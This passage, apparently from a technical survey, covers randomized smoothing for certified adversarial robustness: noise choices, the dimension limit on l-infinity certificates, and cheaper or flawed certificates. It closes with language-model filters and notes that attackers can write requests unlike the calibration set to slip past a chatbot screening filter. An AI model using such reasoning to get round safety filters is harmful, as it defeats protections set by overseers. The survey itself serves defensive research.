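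To find the cause, the team rotated the noise so that the sides of the cube no longer lined up with the pixel axes. The advantage in training accuracy vanished. When they rotated the images instead, it only shrank. They concluded that uniform noise works well with the combination of convolutional networks and natural images. The Wulff crystal theory, which they had used to arrive at cubes, cannot explain this effect because it assumes a given p_A, and how high p_A is depends on training.

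The theory did correctly predict that the shape of the level sets would matter more than the tails. Other noise with cubical level sets, including some with much heavier tails, matched uniform noise after tuning but did not beat it. The formulas explain why, since in high dimension almost all the noise from such a distribution typically lies near the surface of a single cube. On CIFAR-10, cubical noise with an exponential tail has an ℓ1 radius within 0.1% of that of uniform noise at equal variance, for any p_A up to 0.9998.

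For ℓ2 attacks, the new theory brought no gain in accuracy. The team tested several distributions with spherical level sets, and none beat the Gaussian, whose level sets are already the right shape. One family concentrated more of the noise near zero, as other researchers had proposed, but this only reduced the certified radii. For ℓ∞ attacks, spherical noise beat cubical and cross-polytope noise, as expected from the geometry, but the certified radii remain small because of a limit that applies to any choice of noise.

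### Splitting noise

Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* that Lee and colleagues had published the uniform-noise certificate without experiments. Levine and Feizi then beat the 2020 results with a different kind of randomness, which replaces pixel values instead of adding noise to them.

The method scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, then draws a threshold s_i uniformly between 0 and 2λ for each value x_i. If the threshold is below 1, it splits the range into two parts, and the base classifier receives the midpoint of the part that contains x_i. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, every value up to 0.6 becomes 0.3 and every higher value becomes 0.8. If the threshold is above 1, the classifier receives 0.5, which carries no information about the pixel. This version assumes λ is at least 0.5. For smaller λ, the method splits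 the range at several points.

The base classifier receives different inputs for two images only if a threshold falls between their values at some pixel. The probability of this at pixel i is |δ_i|/(2λ), where δ_i is the difference between the two values. The probability that it happens anywhere in the image is at most the sum of these terms, which is the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation divided by 2λ. The certificate is therefore the same as for uniform noise, R = 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

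This bound holds even if the thresholds depend on one another. Levine and Feizi therefore derive all of them from a single random number, adding a different fixed offset for each pixel and wrapping around at 2λ. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so the method can compute p_A exactly by running the base classifier once for each of 2λ × 255 values of that number. At a noise level of 3.5, this takes about 3,090 runs instead of 100,000. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.41 seconds, compared with 13.44 for uniform noise.

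Additive uniform noise doesn't allow this shortcut. Suppose an image has two pixels and both always receive the same noise, between −0.5 and 0.5. The noise then doesn't change the difference between the pixels. A base classifier that checks whether the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4 always outputs yes for the image (0.8, 0.2) and always no for (0.6, 0.4). The share of yes votes falls from 100% to zero over an ℓ1 distance of 0.4, although the certificate would limit the change to 40 percentage points.

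On CIFAR-10, splitting noise certified 72.3% of images at radius 0.5, 51.3% at 2.0 and 36.5% at 4.0, compared with 71.1%, 47.1% and 27.1% for uniform noise. Each figure is the better of the results with and without stability training. Splitting noise also did better on ImageNet at all three noise levels tested.

At moderate noise levels, the gain comes mainly from knowing the probabilities exactly. The certificate loses nothing to sampling error, has no probability of failure, and can use the runner-up class's true probability. At high noise levels, the base classifier also performs better. Under strong uniform noise, a wide range of noisy pixel values carries no information, and the network must learn to ignore it. Splitting noise reduces that range to the single value 0.5.

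These results are compatible with the optimality theorem, which compares only noise added to the image. Splitting noise also has the same radius as uniform noise for a given λ and p_A, so the theorem does not measure its advantage.

Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, later obtained significantly larger ℓ1 certificates for the same classifiers and noise. They use the fact that an altered image must still have pixel values between 0 and 1, since values outside that range would be trivial to detect. A pixel at 0.9, for instance, can rise by only 0.1.

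Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, with 81.0% on CIFAR-10 and 49.9% on ImageNet at ℓ1 radius 3.0. But to estimate p_A, they approximate the network near each image by a linear function, derive an approximate distribution of its outputs under noise, and sample from that distribution instead of running the network on noisy copies. Their confidence bound covers the sampling error but not the approximation error, and their theory so far covers only Gaussian noise.

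Lin and colleagues' own baselines suggest that the approximation is very inaccurate. They used networks trained without noise. When they certified such a network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, by counting its answers under uniform noise, certified accuracy at radius 3.0 was 9.1%, about the rate of guessing among ten classes. If the true p_A were high enough to certify 81% of images, counting would have certified far more than 9.1%. The 81% is therefore not a guarantee of the kind that the other methods provide.

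## What smoothing cannot certify, and attempts to get past the limit

Better noise greatly enlarged the certified radii for ℓ1 attacks, but the radii for ℓ∞ attacks stayed small. Yang and colleagues proved that no better noise could have changed this. If a certificate uses only the probabilities of the base classifier's answers, and the noise still leaves different images distinguishable, the ℓ∞ radius must shrink as images gain pixels.

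The condition about distinguishable images matters because a classifier can be perfectly robust yet useless. Under very wide noise, the noisy copies of any two images look much the same, so the vote hardly changes from one image to another. No small perturbation can then change the result, but the vote also carries almost no information about the image.

### Why useful noise cannot be very robust

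A smoothing scheme assigns to every image a distribution of noisy copies. Most schemes add the same noise everywhere, but the theorem also covers noise that varies from image to image in any way at all. Yang and colleagues call a scheme useful if it meets two conditions:

- **Robustness.** If a base classifier gives some answer with probability at least 1/2 + s on noisy copies of an image, it gives that answer with probability at least 1/2 on noisy copies of every image within distance ε.
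- **Accuracy.** For any two images at distance 1 or more, there is a base classifier that gives some answer with probabilities differing by at least ℓ.

Here ε is the radius that the scheme can certify when p_A is 1/2 + s. Any base classifier may be used to meet the accuracy condition, even one built only to tell those two images apart.

The proof compares distributions by their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of outcomes. Robustness requires this distance to be at most 2s for images within ε of each other, and accuracy requires it to be at least ℓ for images at distance 1 or more. A useful scheme therefore maps nearby images to similar distributions and distant images to dissimilar ones. Earlier theorems, several from a 2018 paper co-written by Razenshteyn, imply that such a map yields a linear one with low distortion,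 meaning that it stretches some distances only a little more than others. The distortion is at most a constant times (s/ℓ)^(1/4)/ε, so a large ε would mean very low distortion.

Cotype, a geometric invariant of normed spaces, rules this out for ℓ∞. It describes how lengths add up when vectors are combined with random signs. Suppose d perturbations, each changing a different pixel by 1, are added with random signs. Their sum has length 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, the same as each part. In the space of distributions, such a sum must on average be about √d times as long as its parts, so the map has to stretch the sum about √d times as much as the parts. This means that if the noise leaves a full change to one pixel detectable, a change of about 1/√d to every pixel is also detectable and will change some base classifier's vote.

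The same calculation works for every ℓp norm, including ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The certifiable radius is at most a constant times min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)). For p up to 2 this expression is 1, so the bound does not depend on the dimension d. For ℓ∞ it is 1/√d. Gaussian noise achieves this scaling for every p, and other noise can improve only the constant.

The proof works only when s is at most ℓ/162. Since ℓ cannot exceed 1, the proof limits the radius for votes with p_A up to about 0.506. It does not by itself establish a limit for more confident votes, although the paper's summary states the result without this restriction.

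The accuracy condition is also stricter for ℓ∞ than it looks. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so two images are at ℓ∞ distance 1 if a single pixel is black in one and white in the other. Noise that hides this difference violates the condition, even though a classifier of photographs does not usually depend on any single pixel. According to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), Cohen and colleagues had argued that larger images tolerate more noise. If σ could grow in proportion to √d without loss of accuracy, the ℓ∞ radius under Gaussian noise would not shrink, and the theorem would not rule this out. But experiments have not scaled σ this way. Salman and colleagues used noise levels up to 1.0 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

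### The limit in numbers

For a CIFAR-10 image, 1/√d is about 0.018, or 4.6/255, where 1/255 is the smallest step between pixel values in an ordinary image file. For ImageNet it is 0.66/255, less than one step. The theorem gives the scaling but not the constant, so certified radii can exceed these figures. Under Gaussian noise, for example, the ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, so it exceeds 1/√d whenever the ℓ2 radius exceeds 1.

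Salman and colleagues had already used this conversion in 2019. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. Their best model at that radius certified 68.2% of test images and had a clean accuracy of 86.2%. The best earlier result, also from smoothing, was 63.8%. An ensemble certified by a conservative method reached 63.6%, but its clean accuracy was only 64.1%.

On ImageNet, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52. SmoothAdv improved on the best earlier certified accuracy at this radius by 8.2 percentage points. Its accuracy at this radius lies between the 45% it certifies at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 and the 28% it certifies at 2.0. The certified ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 is larger than 0.66/255, which is possible because σ and p_A were high enough.

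Certifying robustness to ℓ∞ attacks quickly becomes infeasible as the attacks get larger. The usual CIFAR-10 benchmark allows changes of up to 8/255, which corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and the best 2019 models certify about 25% of images at that radius. On ImageNet with σ = 1.0, the sampling limit of 3.8σ corresponds to an ℓ∞ limit of 2.5/255.

### The same limit from other assumptions

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, reached the same scaling with a simpler argument, which assumes that the noise on every pixel is independent and follows the same symmetric distribution. If a base classifier adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent noise largely cancels. An attacker who raises every pixel by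 t raises the total by td, so a change of order σ/√d per pixel is enough to overturn the vote.

Their argument needs no accuracy condition, and it holds for every p_A from one half upwards. It limits the ℓ∞ radius to

(σ/√d) × (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B)/(2√2).

With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this is 7.1σ/√d, compared with 2.3σ/√d for the Gaussian certificate, so other independent noise with the same σ could at most about triple the radius. For a family of distributions that includes Laplace and Gaussian noise, Kumar and colleagues show that the possible gain stays within a constant factor even as p_A approaches 1.

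Uniform noise, the best choice in the ℓ1 experiments, certifies a much smaller ℓ∞ radius than Gaussian noise. Its radius is below 2√3σ/d, so it shrinks as 1/d. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, this bound is 0.29/255, while Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 10.7/255 at p_A = 0.99.

A concurrent paper by Blum and colleagues covers almost any noise distribution. According to Yang and colleagues, it shows that noise must change individual pixels by large amounts to protect against ℓp attacks with p above 2. This suggests that the noise will ruin the image, but does not prove that accurate classification is impossible. The cotype theorem limits the radius itself and allows the noise to depend on the image, but it requires the accuracy condition.

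### Using more than one probability

Yang and colleagues suggested getting past the limit by collecting more information about the base classifier than p_A alone. They cited a 2019 algorithm by Dvijotham and colleagues that did this but ran about 100 times slower than certification using only p_A.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also measures the top class's probability under a second noise distribution. For Gaussian noise, the worst-case base classifier is a half-space, and matching p_A under the first distribution fixes that half-space's probability under the second. If the measured probability is different, the base classifier cannot be that half-space, so the certificate no longer has to allow for it.

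They prove that the resulting ℓ2 radius can grow in proportion to √d, under assumptions they call mild. Dividing by √d then gives an ℓ∞ radius that does not shrink as images grow. In theory, this is the clearest way past the limit, and it drops exactly the assumption that Yang and his co-authors had singled out. But the result describes only how the radius grows with d for base classifiers that meet the assumptions, and they say only that the method "may be able to break the curse of dimensionality". In 2023, *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* still found a lot of theory about the limit and little work on overcoming it.

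In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Delattre, Caillon and colleagues use the base classifier's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the classifier's output can change between nearby inputs. A half-space classifier jumps from one answer to the other at its boundary, so this bound rules it out. They report higher certified accuracy and a smaller gap between the robustness that smoothing can prove and how well smoothed classifiers withstand real attacks.

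With this gain, smoothing loses some of its main advantage, that it needs no knowledge of the network. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and the available bounds often take a lot of computation or are very loose.

Yang and colleagues stated the theorem for two classes, so the other route they named was to exploit the many classes that most problems have. However, existing certificates compare the top class with one other class at a time, and the theorem applies to each such comparison.

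Delattre and colleagues made these comparisons more precise. Using the runner-up's true probability, p_B, instead of 1 − p_A requires confidence bounds that hold for all classes at once. With ImageNet's thousand classes, each bound gets only a thousandth of the permitted failure probability, which makes it loose. Their method sorts the classes into a few groups after a small first sample and divides the failure probability among the groups. It can then certify some images with p_A below one half, which the short formula cannot. The method cannot change the scaling for independent noise, because the bound of Kumar and colleagues already includes p_B.

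### Changing the noise or the input

Researchers have also varied the noise level σ with the input, mainly because low noise suits images near a decision boundary and high noise suits images far from it. This drops none of the theorem's assumptions. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that earlier methods of this kind lacked valid guarantees and that σ can hardly vary in high dimension.

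Certification allows the noise level σ to vary only slightly between nearby images, because Gaussian noise in d dimensions almost always has a length close to σ√d. A base classifier could detect σ from the length alone and change its answer accordingly, and the certificate must hold even in that case. For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999, nothing can be certified if σ at the neighbouring image is less than 95.3% of its value at the first. For ImageNet the threshold is 99.4%. Súkeník and colleagues built a valid method within these restrictions, which eased some of the problems of constant noise on CIFAR-10.

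Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, reduce the dimension instead. (Their method shares only its name with the 2025 system that chooses σ for each image.) They divide each 2×2 block of pixels along its diagonals, which gives two sub-images with half the pixels each. A separate base classifier votes on noisy copies of each sub-image, and the method adds up the two sets of probabilities. If p and q are the top class's probabilities in the two votes, the certified ℓ2 radius is

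R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(q)).

When p and q are equal, this is √2 times the ordinary radius, because an attacker has to overcome both votes. A perturbation spread evenly over the two halves has only 1/√2 of its total length in each half.

The certificate uses two probabilities where the theorem allows one, but the gain is a constant factor. The paper presents it as a remedy for an ℓ2 radius that falls as 1/√d. But the bound the paper cites multiplies 1/√d by the typical length of the noise, which grows as √d when σ is fixed, so the ℓ2 radius of ordinary smoothing does not fall with dimension when σ and p_A are held constant.

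For networks trained on Gaussian noise, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 42.4% to 50.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.4% to 52.0% on ImageNet. Xia and colleagues report a larger gain with a diffusion denoiser, from 57.8% to 67.9% on CIFAR-10, but this result does not have the same guarantee. The proof requires each classifier to see only its own half of the image, whereas the diffusion version recombines the noisy halves before denoising. Xia and colleagues justify this with the empirical assumption that an adversarial perturbation has little influence on the denoiser. An attack designed to exploit the denoiser might violate that assumption.

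### Cheaper certificates and what they guarantee

Lin and colleagues found that certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies on a data-centre GPU took 9.8 seconds for CIFAR-10 and about two minutes for ImageNet. Their own method took 0.7 and 10.8 seconds, but its ℓ1 and ℓ2 figures rest on the same approximation and are not guarantees.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. They run a quick test on each input, such as checking whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold using a separate set of unlabelled inputs so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs pass the test even though a perturbation has changed their answer.

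On ImageNet, at the small ℓ2 radius of 0.14, the test certifies 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies. Certification takes one run of the network instead of 1,950, although finding the majority answer takes another 50 runs. If the system uses ordinary smoothing whenever the test fails to certify an image, it certifies 72% of images but needs 829 runs on average.

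The 5% limit is an average over inputs and possible calibration sets, so it may not hold for a particular image or class. It also assumes that the unperturbed images come from the same distribution as the calibration set. An attacker who can choose an unusual starting image can violate that assumption.

Another shortcut is to discard noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure, which raises the winning class's share of the remaining votes. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that putting this share into the usual formula can give a false certificate. Suppose a system discards nine copies in ten and one class wins 90% of the rest. The smoothing proof concerns that class's share of all the copies, which is only 9%. The proportion discarded can also change when the image is perturbed.

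In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. Khilji and colleagues also found answers that changed within the radii claimed for AuditVotes, a published filter. The guarantee holds again if the certificate counts discarded copies in the total, and the usual formula remains correct if the set of retained inputs is convex.

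### Language and multimodal models

The smoothing guarantee applies to any model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, including a multimodal model that receives an image with a fixed question and picks from a fixed list of replies. Adding Gaussian noise to the image protects the reply against ℓ2 changes to the image, with the same formula as before and the same weakness against ℓ∞ changes. Changes to the question are not covered. Free-form replies rarely repeat word for word, so they must be sorted into classes before a majority vote, and the certificate then covers only the class.

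Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so a certificate for a language model has to specify which edits the attacker may make, such as inserting or deleting a certain number of tokens (the words and word fragments that the model reads), and it needs random edits instead of Gaussian noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that if the attacker may insert tokens, the system has to consider every text it could get by deleting tokens from the one it received, since the original is among them. A paraphrase that changes most of the words falls outside any small limit on insertions and deletions, even if the meaning stays the same.

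The researchers present their one-run test as a way to make certificates practical for language models, where thousands of runs per input would take far too much computation. Its guarantee would still be an average over many texts, and it assumes that new texts resemble those in the calibration set. That assumption is hard to meet for a filter that screens requests to a chatbot, because people who want to get past the filter can write requests unlike any in the set.
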